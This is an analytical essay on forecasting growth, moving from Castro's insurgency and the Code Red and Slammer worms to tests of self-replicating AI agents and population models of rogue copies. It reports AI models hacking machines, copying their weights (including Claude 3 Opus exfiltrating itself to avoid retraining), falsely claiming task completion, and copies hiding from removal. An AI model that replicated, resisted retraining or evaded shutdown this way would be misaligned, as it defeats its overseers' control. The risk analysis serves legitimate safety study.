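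Frequent reporting makes this worse. A force that doubles every 118 days, as Castro's did according to the longest series of figures, grows by 0.6% a day, 4% a week and 19% a month, but more than eightfold in a year. The CIA's *Central Intelligence Bulletin* (1958) for 4 April covered the threatened strike and the control of Santiago, but gave no figure for the rebels' strength. Even with a figure, no reader could have detected daily growth of 0.6%, because estimates differed by a factor of five. If each report compares the group only with the previous issue, the comparisons will keep showing little change, while a yearly comparison would be much more alarming.

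Anchoring is a related habit. Heuer explains in *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, a chapter of his book, that people often pick a natural starting point, adjust it as new information arrives, and usually adjust too little. Wickens, Ketels and colleagues (2010) add in *The Anchoring Heuristic in Intelligence Integration* that giving extra weight to the first reports is a particular problem in a changing situation, because the oldest information is the most likely to be out of date.

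But anchoring on the previous estimate does not by itself make exponential growth look linear. Suppose a force doubles between reports, and analysts always move halfway from their old figure to what the new evidence shows. If they start with a correct count of 100, they report 150 when there are 200 fighters, 275 when there are 400 and about 1,070 when there are 1,600. Their estimates settle at two-thirds of the true number and then double with every report, as the force does. If they move only a fifth of the way each time, their estimates settle at one-third. Anchoring therefore makes the count too low, much as a reporting delay would. The forecast becomes linear only if analysts also anchor on the latest increase and expect the next one to be the same size.

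Governments can also miss growth because of the questions they ask. The estimates of November 1958 addressed whether Castro could take power within the next few months. If a force doubles every 118 days, the correct answer to "can it win within three months?" is no until the force has almost 60% of the strength it needs. A series of these correct answers will sound reassuring until very late. The same happens when officials wait for a group to reach a certain size before they pay attention to it. If they had a usable count, officials would see the problem earlier by asking for the group's doubling time and the date it would reach a dangerous size.

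### Signs other than size

Usable counts are rare, so analysts have looked for other signs that a rebellion is growing. The CIA's *Guide to the Analysis of Insurgency*, from the mid-1980s, has separate sections on incipient insurgencies and on late-stage indicators of successful ones. The late-stage indicators are more about the government than the rebels, and cover its loss of domestic and foreign support, of control over people and territory, and of the power to coerce.

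All four signs were visible in Cuba by 16 December 1958. The CIA's memorandum of that day reported that business circles wanted Batista gone, that he had failed to get large-scale military aid, that the rebels dominated most of Oriente, and that the government had arrested many officers for conspiracy or cowardice. These signs show an army's collapse better than any estimate of rebel numbers, but this report came only about two weeks before the government fell. The memorandum of 3 November had already included several of them, yet it concluded that the rebels probably could not seize power in the next few months. A checklist can direct analysts to the right evidence without showing them how soon a government will fall.

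RAND's *Understanding Proto-Insurgencies* (2007), by the political scientist Daniel Byman, deals with the earlier stage. Byman argues that to become an insurgency, a small group must create a politically relevant identity, adopt a cause that is popular beyond its own members, dominate its rivals and find a sanctuary from the police and army. Support from a foreign state can help, while violence can backfire because few people approve of it.

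These conditions affect a group's net growth rate. A popular cause and the defeat of rivals bring in more recruits, while a sanctuary reduces losses. An analyst who learns that a group of 50 has just found a safe base therefore has reason to expect faster growth before any new count could show it. But the analyst can't tell from these conditions how much faster the group will grow, and a group may meet several of them and still fail.

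Byman's conditions would have given a mixed result for Castro. By November 1958 he had a sanctuary in the mountains and supporters abroad who sent money and supplies, but the CIA judged that he had not won over organised labour or most of the public. Two attempts at a general strike had failed. An analyst who applied the conditions strictly might have doubted his chances as much as the CIA did.

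## Measured growth of self-copying software, from worms to AI agents

Researchers have minute-by-minute counts of some computer worms, whereas no one has a reliable monthly count of a young rebel army. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without human help. Each copy looks for more computers, so a worm's growth can compound like an epidemic's. As far as the public record shows, AI agents have copied themselves only in tests, so worms are the best evidence of how self-copying software spreads in uncontrolled conditions.

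### Code Red and Slammer

The first version of the Code Red worm, which appeared in July 2001, grew linearly. Because of a programming mistake, every copy tried the same lists of addresses, so new copies mostly repeated the work of old ones. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) reports that this version never infected many machines. On 19 July a second version began to spread, in which each copy tried different addresses. *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and Brown) reports that it infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours. A straight-line forecast based on the first version's growth over a week would have been right about that version, but the data behind it gave no indication of how fast the second would spread.

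Staniford and colleagues found that logistic growth described the spread of the second version reasonably well. The growth rate r is the number of other computers that each copy can infect per hour at the start. They estimated r at 1.8 from the traffic reaching one organisation, while Moore and colleagues fitted a value of 1.6 to a count of infected addresses. These rates give an initial doubling time of 23 to 26 minutes.

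On the curve that Moore and colleagues fitted, the worm had infected about 120 computers by 11:00 UTC, 600 by noon and 180,000 by 16:00. An observer at noon who assumed the last hour's increase would repeat every hour would have expected about 2,500 by 16:00, too low by a factor of about 70. Growth slowed noticeably after 16:30, as uninfected targets became scarce. The worm's author had programmed it to stop spreading at midnight, but by then it had infected most of the computers it could reach.

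Slammer, which began to spread on 25 January 2003, was far faster. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that each copy at first infected about seven computers a minute. Growth slowed after about three minutes, before the worm ran out of targets, because its own traffic was clogging the networks. The worm still infected more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes.

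| Outbreak | Computers infected | New infections per copy at the start | Doubling time (ln 2 / r) | Growth slowed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, 19 July 2001 | more than 359,000 | 1.6 to 1.8 an hour | 23 to 26 minutes | about 6½ hours |
| Code Red, 1 August 2001 | about 275,000 | 0.7 an hour | 59 minutes | about 17 hours |
| Slammer, 25 January 2003 | at least 75,000 | 7 a minute | 6 seconds | about 3 minutes |

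The Slammer report gives longer doubling times, 8.5 seconds for Slammer and 37 minutes for Code Red, and many later accounts repeat them. Both figures match 1/r, the time one copy needs to infect one other computer. But new copies start infecting others during that time, so the population grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, instead of 2. If the figures were calculated this way, specialists in worm growth left out some of the compounding. Over Slammer's first minute, doubling every 8.5 seconds would produce 130-fold growth, while seven infections a minute per copy would produce 1,100-fold growth.

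### What the worm counts could and could not show

An epidemic's maximum size is hard to estimate from early counts, but a worm that tries addresses at random is a partial exception. Its growth rate depends on the number of vulnerable computers, because the more there are, the more often a random try finds one. Code Red grew more slowly when it returned on 1 August than it had in July, and Staniford and colleagues inferred that slightly less than 40% as many computers were still vulnerable. Moore and colleagues, however, counted 275,000 infected addresses that day, 77% of the July total.

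The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how many computers were vulnerable. Each copy of Slammer tried about 4,000 addresses a second out of 4.3 billion possible ones. For each copy to infect seven computers a minute at that rate, about 125,000 computers had to be vulnerable, and researchers saw at least 75,000 infected. For Code Red, at 11 tries a second, the calculation gives about 170,000, half the number it actually infected. An estimate within a factor of two would be very good at this stage of an epidemic, but the calculation requires knowing how the worm works as well as how many computers it has infected.

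Infected computers were also hard to count. Between 2 and 16 August, Moore and colleagues saw two million addresses spreading Code Red, but never more than 143,000 in any ten minutes. Many home and office computers get a new address when they reconnect, so a single machine could appear many times, but several machines can also share one address, which makes the count too low. A running total of addresses cannot show a fall in the number of active copies, because it can only rise.

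Misjudged growth probably explains little of the slow response to these worms. More than three weeks before the July outbreak, Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw that Code Red used. Moore and colleagues surveyed the infected computers after the outbreak and found that the number of patched machines rose by only about 1.5% a day, despite heavy news coverage and predictions that the worm would return. The patched share rose from 32% to 64% only after the worm returned. Many owners may not have known that their computers were running the vulnerable software.

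Slammer spread too fast for anyone to misjudge its growth. Many sites began blocking its traffic within an hour, but *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), a journal article by the same researchers, concludes that even the earliest blocking came long after the worm had infected nearly every computer it could. A perfect forecast at the end of the first minute would have left only a few minutes to act.

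### Tests of AI agents

An AI agent has much more to copy than a worm. The Slammer worm was 376 bytes long. An agent needs its language model's weights (the numbers learned in training), software to run them, and a harness, which is a program that lets the model use a computer. The weights of one model in the tests described below are about 119 gigabytes, some 300 million times the size of Slammer.

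*RepliBench*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), separately tests whether a model can obtain its own weights, get money or computing power, install itself on new machines and keep its access to them. In 2025 the best of seven models scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. Models did well at renting computers but failed to get past identity checks and struggled to set up copies that would last.

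It is easy to read too much into these scores. A task counts as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, so a model with a 7% chance of success on each independent attempt would score about 50%. UK AISI also tested the parts separately, and a model that can do each part may still fail to do them all in a row. The institute therefore doesn't treat success as proof that a model can replicate. It does treat failure as evidence that a model can't, though this evidence is ambiguous because some models avoided tasks or falsely claimed to have finished them.

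Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested the whole copying process in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, and 11 of 32 AI systems copied themselves when asked to. The systems already had access to the place where the copy would go, whereas a worm has to gain that access itself.

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, an American organisation that studies risks from AI, told agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer and leave a working copy of a model there.

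| Model | Released | Working copies / attempts, without refusals | Success without refusals | Success with refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 / 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 / 37 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 / 36 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 / 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 / 36 | 33% | 15% |
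| Qwen3.5-122B | not given | 9 / 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | not given | 16 / 48 | 33% | 27% |

The rise from 6% for Opus 4 to 81% for Opus 4.6 is too large to be chance, even with 36 attempts each. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 2% to 18% for Opus 4 and 65% to 90% for Opus 4.6. The tests measured ability, not the number of copies in existence.

The improvement came from the steps after the break-in. Opus 4 gained full control of the target computer in all 36 attempts, and Opus 4.6 did so in 35 of 36. The older model failed later, when it had to transfer the weights and get them running. Because the break-in was easy for both models, the 81% is weak evidence about how either would perform against a well-defended machine.

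The Claude and GPT models did not copy themselves. As Min (2026) explains in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*, their weights are not public, so the models installed Qwen3.5-122B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that anyone can download. Only the Qwen models in the study fully replicated themselves.

Air and colleagues then tested whether copies could make further copies. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of attempts on the first computer, its copies in 9% on a second, and their copies in 6% on a third. Each computer had a different flaw, so the decline does not necessarily mean that the copies were getting worse. At these rates, if each copy had one attempt, about one chain in a thousand would get through all three computers.

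In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B did complete such a chain, moving from Canada to the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single instruction. The researchers ended the run while the last copy was still working. The number of copies grew linearly from one to four, because each copy had only one new target, which the researchers had prepared. The run therefore gives the time needed for one copy (about 54 minutes) but no doubling time.

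### A simulation of 13,000 copies

Palisade also built a public simulator that extends the test results to a world with unlimited targets. A simulated Opus produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. That is 13.7 doublings, or one about every 53 minutes.

A simple calculation gives almost the same figure. Suppose every copy makes one attempt every 45 minutes and 81% of attempts succeed. The population then grows by a factor of 1.81 in each round, and after sixteen rounds there are about 13,300 copies.

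This growth requires every new copy to be as capable as Opus 4.6. In the experiment the new copies were Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeded only 19% of the time. The same sixteen rounds would produce 16 copies at that rate, or 96 at Qwen3.6-27B's rate of 33%. The simulation is therefore better read as showing what might happen once a downloadable model is as capable as Opus 4.6 was. Air and colleagues say they tested the Claude and GPT models for a similar reason, to estimate how well open models might do as they catch up.

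Palisade's researchers call the result an upper limit. Their test computers had weak defences, the agents knew which machine to attack, and the simulated supply of machines never ran out. Another 12 hours at the same pace would give about 170 million copies, each on a computer with at least one powerful data-centre processor. Growth would slow long before that for lack of targets, as Code Red's did. The simulation also leaves out the copies that defenders would find and remove, and those removals would lower the net growth rate.

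Copying time also limits growth. Air and colleagues found that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. If copies work on one target at a time, their number can't double faster than that, however good they become at breaking in. Slammer could double in seconds because a whole copy fitted into a single packet of data.

### Real defences

Security experts who commented on the study thought copies this large would be conspicuous. Jeff Watkins, of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, said that moving a large model is very different from copying a small worm (Live Science, *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*). Transferring hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably generate a lot of suspicious traffic. Watkins also considered it unfeasible for the most powerful models to spread this way, because they need so much hardware.

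Air and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. Large transfers and newly started models are routine at sites that do machine learning, which are also the sites with suitable processors. The agents also worked differently from run to run, which makes them harder to recognise. Companies are slow to notice intruders, taking a median of 10 days according to a 2024 industry report that the study cites.

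Both sides may be right about different networks. A 119-gigabyte transfer would stand out in an ordinary office but might not in a computing centre. But if an agent can hide only where there are powerful processors, it can spread to few places. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is finding computers with such processors that are both reachable and vulnerable, and they did not test whether agents could find them.

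Smaller models would weaken this obstacle. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, with cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters, small by current standards, got a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Small models could already do many of the steps separately but made mistakes when combining them. Stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests, and if small models keep improving at their past rate, they will be able to do the same by the end of 2026.

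Zhou and Freeman expect such an agent to have a doubling time of days. If it were three days, growing from one copy to 13,000 would take about six weeks instead of 12 hours. Defenders would have much more time, but the maximum number of copies would be far higher, because there are many more household devices than data-centre processors and no central point for shutting the copies down. The doubling time is a forecast from tests, and nobody has measured it in an outbreak.

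### Ability and inclination

In all of these replication tests, researchers asked the models to copy themselves or another model, so the results measure ability and don't show whether a model would do it unasked. Air and colleagues make this distinction and cite UK AISI, which reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication, although success on its tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

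Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they had access to a group of computers and their work was in difficulty. In another experiment, Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials after researchers had trained it on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% in the comparison group. Researchers designed these situations to provoke the behaviour, so we can't infer from the results how often it would occur in ordinary use.

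Agents may also spread software other than themselves. According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other*, agents with conflicting assignments on one test machine wrote self-copying malware against one another within four hours. The models that wrote the malware did not copy themselves.

Where the inclination to spread comes from may not matter much for a population's growth. Code Red had no goals, and its author programmed it to spread. Watkins likewise worries less about models that escape on their own than about criminals who use them to speed up familiar attacks. If someone deliberately released a self-copying agent, the model would need no inclination of its own to spread, but the agent would still have to find targets and survive on them.

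### What has happened outside tests

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a self-sustaining population of AI agents that copy themselves from computer to computer outside a test. In May, Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quoted a security expert named O'Reilly, who knew of nobody who had done this in the wild with locally run language models. In June, other researchers published a paper on an AI worm, but they had also built theirs in a laboratory, according to Forrester's *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical*. In October, Zhou and Freeman still wrote about such a population as a future possibility. An unnoticed outbreak is conceivable, since an operator who wanted to stay hidden would not announce one.

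The many reports of agents breaking rules on real websites could easily be mistaken for the early part of a growth curve. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes agents, apparently OpenAI's, that posted messages to one another on obscure sites and reused other people's access keys. When the article appeared on 9 September, OpenAI had published details of only one incident, an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. By 16 October the company had published 19 cases, according to Fortune's October article *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

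The total number of reported cases rose from 1 to 19 in 37 days, doubling about every nine days, but most of the 19 dated from May or June. The total rose in the autumn because outsiders searched for traces and the company published old cases, so its growth rate reflects how fast cases were found and published. On one chemistry site, for example, agents made nearly 30 edits between May and July that Nolan could not report until September.

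Anthropic's public count rose in a similar way, from zero to three in a day without any new incident. At the end of July, the company disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during testing. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company found the cases by reviewing more than 141,000 past test runs. This disclosure is more informative than most because it includes the number of runs, which gives a rate of about one case per 47,000 runs.

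Reporting delays normally hide growth, but publishing a backlog quickly can make a steady rate look like growth. If a company has one incident a month for a year, then publishes one, three and eight of them over the next three months, the published total of 1, 4 and 12 looks exponential. Sorting cases by the date they happened corrects this, but the most recent months will then show too few cases until investigators catch up. So the 19 cases don't show that incidents became rarer after June, either.

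These tallies also don't measure replication. Neither Nolan nor Chan describes an agent that installed its own weights on somebody else's computer. The websites had many agents because someone had started many.

### Agents that people start

The number of agents that people start on purpose has probably grown very fast. Axios' *The bot population bomb* describes a boom in early 2026 that included OpenClaw, an assistant that people usually run on their own computers, and Moltbook, a discussion forum for bots. The investor Rohit Krishnan predicted that the world would get to "a trillion agents very quickly", or about 125 for every person. But Axios doesn't give a count of agents at any date, so we can't calculate a growth rate from its report and extrapolate it.

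This growth may also compound, since people who like a tool recommend it to others. But these agents multiply only while people choose to start new ones and pay for them. Axios says that running large groups of agents is expensive and exhausting, and expects the costs to exceed the benefits unless the tools prove very useful. Many agents also depend on a model that a company runs on its own computers. If OpenClaw uses such a model, copying OpenClaw to another machine does not copy the model, and the company can cut off access.

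Once it is running, a self-copying agent with its own weights has no such dependence and doesn't need a customer. It needs a computer it can break into and enough time there to make the next copy. A census that counted both kinds of agent together could therefore show years of growth from ordinary sales, and a handful of self-copying agents would not visibly change the total.

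## What a small number of self-replicating AI agents can tell an observer

Suppose investigators found twenty self-copying AI agents running on other people's computers. Their future number would depend on how fast the agents made new copies and how fast they lost old ones. Twenty copies could become 100,000 within six months or disappear, and investigators could not tell from the count alone which was more likely.

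### Copies gained and copies lost

A birth-and-death model describes both possibilities. Each copy makes new working copies at a rate of b a day. It disappears at a rate of d a day, because somebody shuts it down, its access expires or its money runs out. The net growth rate is b − d, and a population that starts with n₀ copies has an average size after t days of

n₀e^((b − d)t)

Chance matters a great deal while the population is small. Let q be the probability that one copy and all its descendants eventually die out. The next event in the copy's life is either its loss, with probability d/(b + d), or a successful copying, with probability b/(b + d). A copying leaves two copies, and both lines must then die out, which has probability q². So

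q = d/(b + d) + (b/(b + d))q²

This equation has two solutions, q = 1 and q = d/b. If b is larger than d, the chance that one copy's line eventually dies out is d/b, because the chance of having died out by a given day starts at zero and rises only as far as the smaller solution. If the lines are independent, the lines of n copies all die out with probability (d/b)^n. If d is at least as large as b, extinction is certain.

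The rates in this example are invented, since nobody has measured real ones.

| Starting with 20 copies, b = 0.30 a day | d = 0.25 a day | d = 0.31 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Average life of a copy (1/d) | 4 days | 3.2 days |
| Net growth per day | +5% | −1% |
| Chance that one copy's line dies out | 83% | 100% |
| Chance that all 20 lines die out | 2.6% | 100% |
| Average population on day 30 | 90 | 15 |
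| Average population reaches 100,000 | about day 170 | never |

With d at 0.25, the population is growing by about 4.5 copies a day by day 30. Someone who assumed it would keep adding 4.5 copies a day would expect it to reach 100,000 in about 61 years, but it would actually take another 140 days. However, someone who assumed that self-copying software always grows exponentially would be badly wrong if d were 0.31, even though the only difference is that the average copy would last 3.2 days instead of 4.

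The 2.6% also depends on copies being lost independently. If all twenty had entered through the same software flaw or used the same stolen account, a single patch or cancellation could eliminate them all.

### Reading the first few weeks

Watching the population for a week would tell an observer little about whether it is growing or shrinking. With d at 0.25, the count is higher after seven days than at the start about three quarters of the time. With d at 0.31, it is higher more than a third of the time, even though the population will eventually die out. A rise over the first week is therefore only about twice as likely in the growing population as in the shrinking one. After a month, the average counts are 90 and 15, which are much easier to tell apart, but the growing population's count still has a standard deviation of 59.

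Surviving populations also seem to grow faster than they really do. If a single copy starts with a daily birth rate b of 0.30 and a daily death rate d of 0.25, its line dies out by day 30 about 80% of the time. The remaining lines average 22 copies, which looks like a doubling every week, although the underlying doubling time is two weeks. Investigators are more likely to find a line that survived, just as conflict datasets mostly contain rebel groups that got past their first months. An exponential curve drawn from one copy to 22 would therefore exaggerate future growth.

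### What to measure

The net growth rate is a small difference between two larger rates, so a modest error in either one can change it substantially. If the removal rate d were 0.275 instead of 0.25, an error of 10%, the doubling time would be 28 days instead of 14. Investigators could check whether copying outpaces removal by tracing how many new copies each old one made before it was removed. The average is b/d, which is 1.2 when d is 0.25 and 0.97 when d is 0.31. Like the reproduction number of an epidemic, this ratio doesn't include time, so they would also need dates to estimate the doubling time.

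Observers would first have to agree on what counts as a copy. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) count only active systems that can help to add more systems. They exclude copied weights that nobody is running, and they count a controlling program and its subordinate agents as one. On cheap hardware, counting machines instead could give a much larger number. Zhou and Freeman ran a single model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android television boxes. In a setup like theirs, a count of infected boxes would be 15 times the number of agents.

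Reports of "rogue" agents have so far not added to this count. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) explains that agents have broken out of their own systems and hacked into others, but that full escape from human control remains hypothetical.

Two separate searches can give a rough estimate of how many copies remain undetected. Suppose one team finds 12 copies, another finds 10, and 4 are on both lists. The second team found 4 of the first team's 12 copies, or a third. If its 10 copies are also a third of the total, there are about 30 copies. The teams have found 18 between them, so about 12 remain undetected. But if both teams search the same well-monitored networks, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

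A search that finds nothing is much better evidence against a large population than against a small one. If a search has a 10% chance of finding any given copy, it has about a 12% chance of missing all of them when there are 20, and almost no chance when there are 100. So the lack of any public report of self-sustaining agents makes a large population unlikely, unless the agents are all hidden where nobody looks, but it doesn't rule out a handful.

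A delay before removal takes effect gives the population time to grow, and a larger population is harder to eliminate even if defenders remove the same share of it. With d at 0.25, the population doubles during a two-week delay. If defenders remove 90% of 20 copies, two remain, and both lines die out by chance 69% of the time. If they remove 90% of 1,000, the remaining 100 have almost no chance of dying out and grow back to 1,000 in 46 days. After that, only a lasting change in b or d will contain them.

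### How a population might sustain itself

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a threat called rogue replication, in which agents earn money, acquire hardware and grow into a large population. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the result as a self-sustaining population that outlives its original task and runs without anyone's authorisation. UK AISI thinks the harm could range from something like a persistent spam bot to costly cyberattacks, and warns that such a population may be especially hard to reverse.

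Money could make the growth compound. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a copy earns $60 a day, pays $50 a day for computing and needs $200 to set up another copy. It can afford a new copy every 20 days, so b is 0.05, and each new copy starts saving for another. But a $10 fall in daily earnings would reduce b to zero. Even without such a fall, the population would shrink if a hosting company closed these accounts after ten days on average, because d would then be 0.1, which is higher than b.

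There is limited evidence that agents could support themselves financially. In UK AISI's 2025 tests, models could handle cryptocurrency transactions and sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. But they failed identity checks, which would have kept them out of ordinary banking without human help. UK AISI expected better image generators to improve performance on those checks substantially. A criminal who releases agents deliberately could also provide accounts and starting money, which is one reason to expect a deliberate release to face fewer obstacles than an escape.

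Agents that steal computing power don't pay for it, and they can keep trying after many failures. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, estimates that a complete attack by one experimental AI worm succeeds about 37% of the time. If attempts are independent, an agent that tries five times has a 90% chance of at least one success. The value of b depends on how many attempts succeed per day, so a low success rate per attempt is reassuring only if attempts are slow or failures alert the defenders.

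Removal may also be difficult because, as Air and colleagues point out, agents that have spread have no single off switch. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, no party has the authority to enforce a shutdown across all the organisations involved. A company can limit how many agents it runs and how much they spend, but those limits work only while the agents are using its systems and money.

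### When more agents make each agent more successful

In the birth-and-death model, twenty copies and 2,000 copies have the same growth rate. That may be wrong if agents cooperate. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, N agents work together on one attempt to gain access to more computers, and if it succeeds, each of them can set up more agents. The chance of success is

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β)

where p₀ is the chance measured with N₀ agents and β describes how much additional agents help. Let p* be the chance of success at which gains and losses balance. The population grows on average once it is larger than

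N* = N₀((1 − p₀)/(1 − p*))^(1/β)

In the example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, the balance point is 20%, and β is 0.035, so doubling the number of agents reduces the chance of failure by only 2.4%. Yet a population of 16 shrinks, while one larger than about 463 grows, even though its individual agents are no more capable. Ecologists call such a threshold a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

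This would make a small, shrinking population a poor guide to a large one. A laboratory could test 16 agents, correctly conclude that they can't sustain themselves, and then release thousands that can. Crawley and Tanaka therefore recommend testing gradually larger groups in controlled conditions and repeating the tests for each new generation of models. They note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, while its published results on cybersecurity tasks cover groups of no more than 16.

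The threshold is very uncertain. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, doubling β lowers it from 463 to 86, and halving β raises it to about 13,400. Nobody has measured β for replication. The studies that motivate the formula used other tasks, such as reproducing software with up to 1,024 agents. Crawley and Tanaka present their theory as a toy model and say that it does not show whether any existing population is near a threshold. They also assume that a large group is no easier to detect than a small one and that computing power never becomes scarce.

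The formula probably also makes the threshold too low, because it describes the average population rather than the typical one. A shared attempt succeeds or fails for every agent at once, so luck doesn't even out in a large group. Suppose a success adds 50% to the population and 10% of agents disappear during each attempt. The average population then holds steady if 20% of attempts succeed. But one success and four failures multiply the population by 1.4 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.92, so it shrinks. A typical population holds steady only if about 24% of attempts succeed, which raises the threshold in the example from 463 to about 1,900.

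### Why numbers might stay low

Sceptics expect defenders to find and remove copies faster than agents can make them. If b is 0.30, copies must last less than 3.3 days on average for their number to fall. Companies take a median of 10 days to notice an ordinary intruder, according to the industry report that Air and colleagues cite. If the daily chance of discovery is constant, that corresponds to a d of about 0.07, and each agent would need to make only one copy every two weeks to replace those removed. Ordinary detection would therefore be too slow, and the sceptics' case depends on AI agents being easier to notice than other intruders, which is plausible for agents that transfer more than 100 gigabytes and keep expensive processors busy.

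Companies that host models could remove many agents at once. If agents run a model on its developer's servers with stolen access keys, the developer can cancel the keys. This matters most while models that anyone can download remain too weak for long tasks, because capable agents then depend on a few companies.

Downloadable models are catching up, though the evidence so far comes from simplified tests. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only downloadable model to complete Anthropic's copying test. It reached all eight simulated devices in four of five trials. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents were instructed to spread, and that the target machines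 required no password.

Kurtzer is right that the test shows little about breaking into defended devices or about what agents would do unprompted. The researchers treat the result as an upper bound on success in the real world. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), they also ran the model that directed the copying on a separate server, because the simulated devices were too small for it. In the birth-and-death model, a device that runs a model but can't organise the next copy adds nothing to b. If every device depends on one outside server, shutting down that server would stop the copying.

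Slow hardware also limits growth. The model running across 15 television boxes produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, or about 34,000 a day. At that rate, an agent that needed to write a million tokens to set up its next copy would take about a month. Even if each copy survived for two months, the population could double no faster than about once a month. A smaller or faster model would shorten that time, but an agent on slow devices might lose some of the devices before it finished a copy.

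The number of suitable computers also limits how many agents there can be. As more copies compete for the same badly protected machines, b falls, and it may reach d long before every machine is infected. Earnings may also fall if many agents try the same scam.

### Copies that change

Rates measured at the start may not last. If copies differ in ways they pass on, those that survive longest and copy fastest will become more common. Exact copies have the same weights, but they can differ in their notes, tools and the security flaws they use to break into computers. The weights can differ too if an agent installs a better model.

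A small change in a few copies can matter more than the average. Suppose all 20 copies have a copying rate b of 0.30. Nineteen have a removal rate d of 0.31, but one has learned to hide and has a d of 0.20. The average removal rate is higher than b, so the expected population shrinks at first. After two weeks it is still only about 21, but by day 60 it is more than 400, almost all of them descendants of the hidden copy. An observer who measured the average removal rate in the first week and assumed it would stay the same would have expected the population to die out.

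But the hidden copy's line dies out by chance two times in three, and then the population disappears. Most changes would probably make a copy worse at surviving, or no better. Adaptation can rescue a shrinking population only if a useful change appears, spreads to later copies and survives the first few days. More copies mean more chances for that to happen.

Early experiments give mixed evidence on whether later generations improve. Nolan reports that in Anthropic's tests, small models that left notes for later copies succeeded at a setup task 45% of the time in the first generation and up to 84% in later ones. If setup were the only obstacle, this improvement could raise b from 0.30 to 0.56. In Palisade's experiment, success fell from 19% to 6% over three generations, though each generation faced a different flaw. Neither experiment included defenders who were also learning. Import AI suggests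 that people may need to release defending agents that act like white blood cells, which would let defenses adapt and d change as well.

### Observations that would favour each side

Success rates in tests are useful mainly as signs of what b, the rate of copying, might become. Casanova-Mazet, a security expert, told Live Science that the rapid improvement of models was the new development. But a rise in b leads to sustained growth only if b exceeds d, the rate at which copies are lost, outside the laboratory, so evidence about the survival of copies would be more informative than another high test score.

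| Observation | Favours sustained growth | Favours decline |
|---|---|---|
| New copies made by each old copy before its removal | More than one on average | Fewer than one |
| Later generations under similar defences | Copy as well as the first, or better | Fail more often |
| Computing power | Many unrelated owners | One provider or one kind of flaw |
| Money | Copies pay for themselves and for new copies | An outside person keeps paying |
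| Defenders close one route | Numbers recover by another route | Numbers keep falling |

One agent that installs another shows that b is above zero, and a chain of four shows that copies can make copies, but neither shows that agents are copied faster than they are lost. Sceptics would have to reconsider if copies from an uncontrolled release kept replacing themselves for many times the average copy's lifetime while defenders were actively removing them. People who expect rapid growth would have to reconsider if capable agents repeatedly got loose and every line died out without an unusual effort to stop it.

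Successful containment could be hard to recognise. Suppose defenders raise the daily loss rate, d, from 0.25 to 0.31 when there are 90 copies. A week later the expected count is 84, but more than a third of the time the actual count would be above 90 by chance. Records of individual copies would help sooner. Defenders would see about 190 losses that week, enough to estimate d with a standard error of about 7% and detect that it had risen. They would see about as many new copies and could estimate the copying rate, b, with a similar error, so they still couldn't tell whether d now exceeded b.
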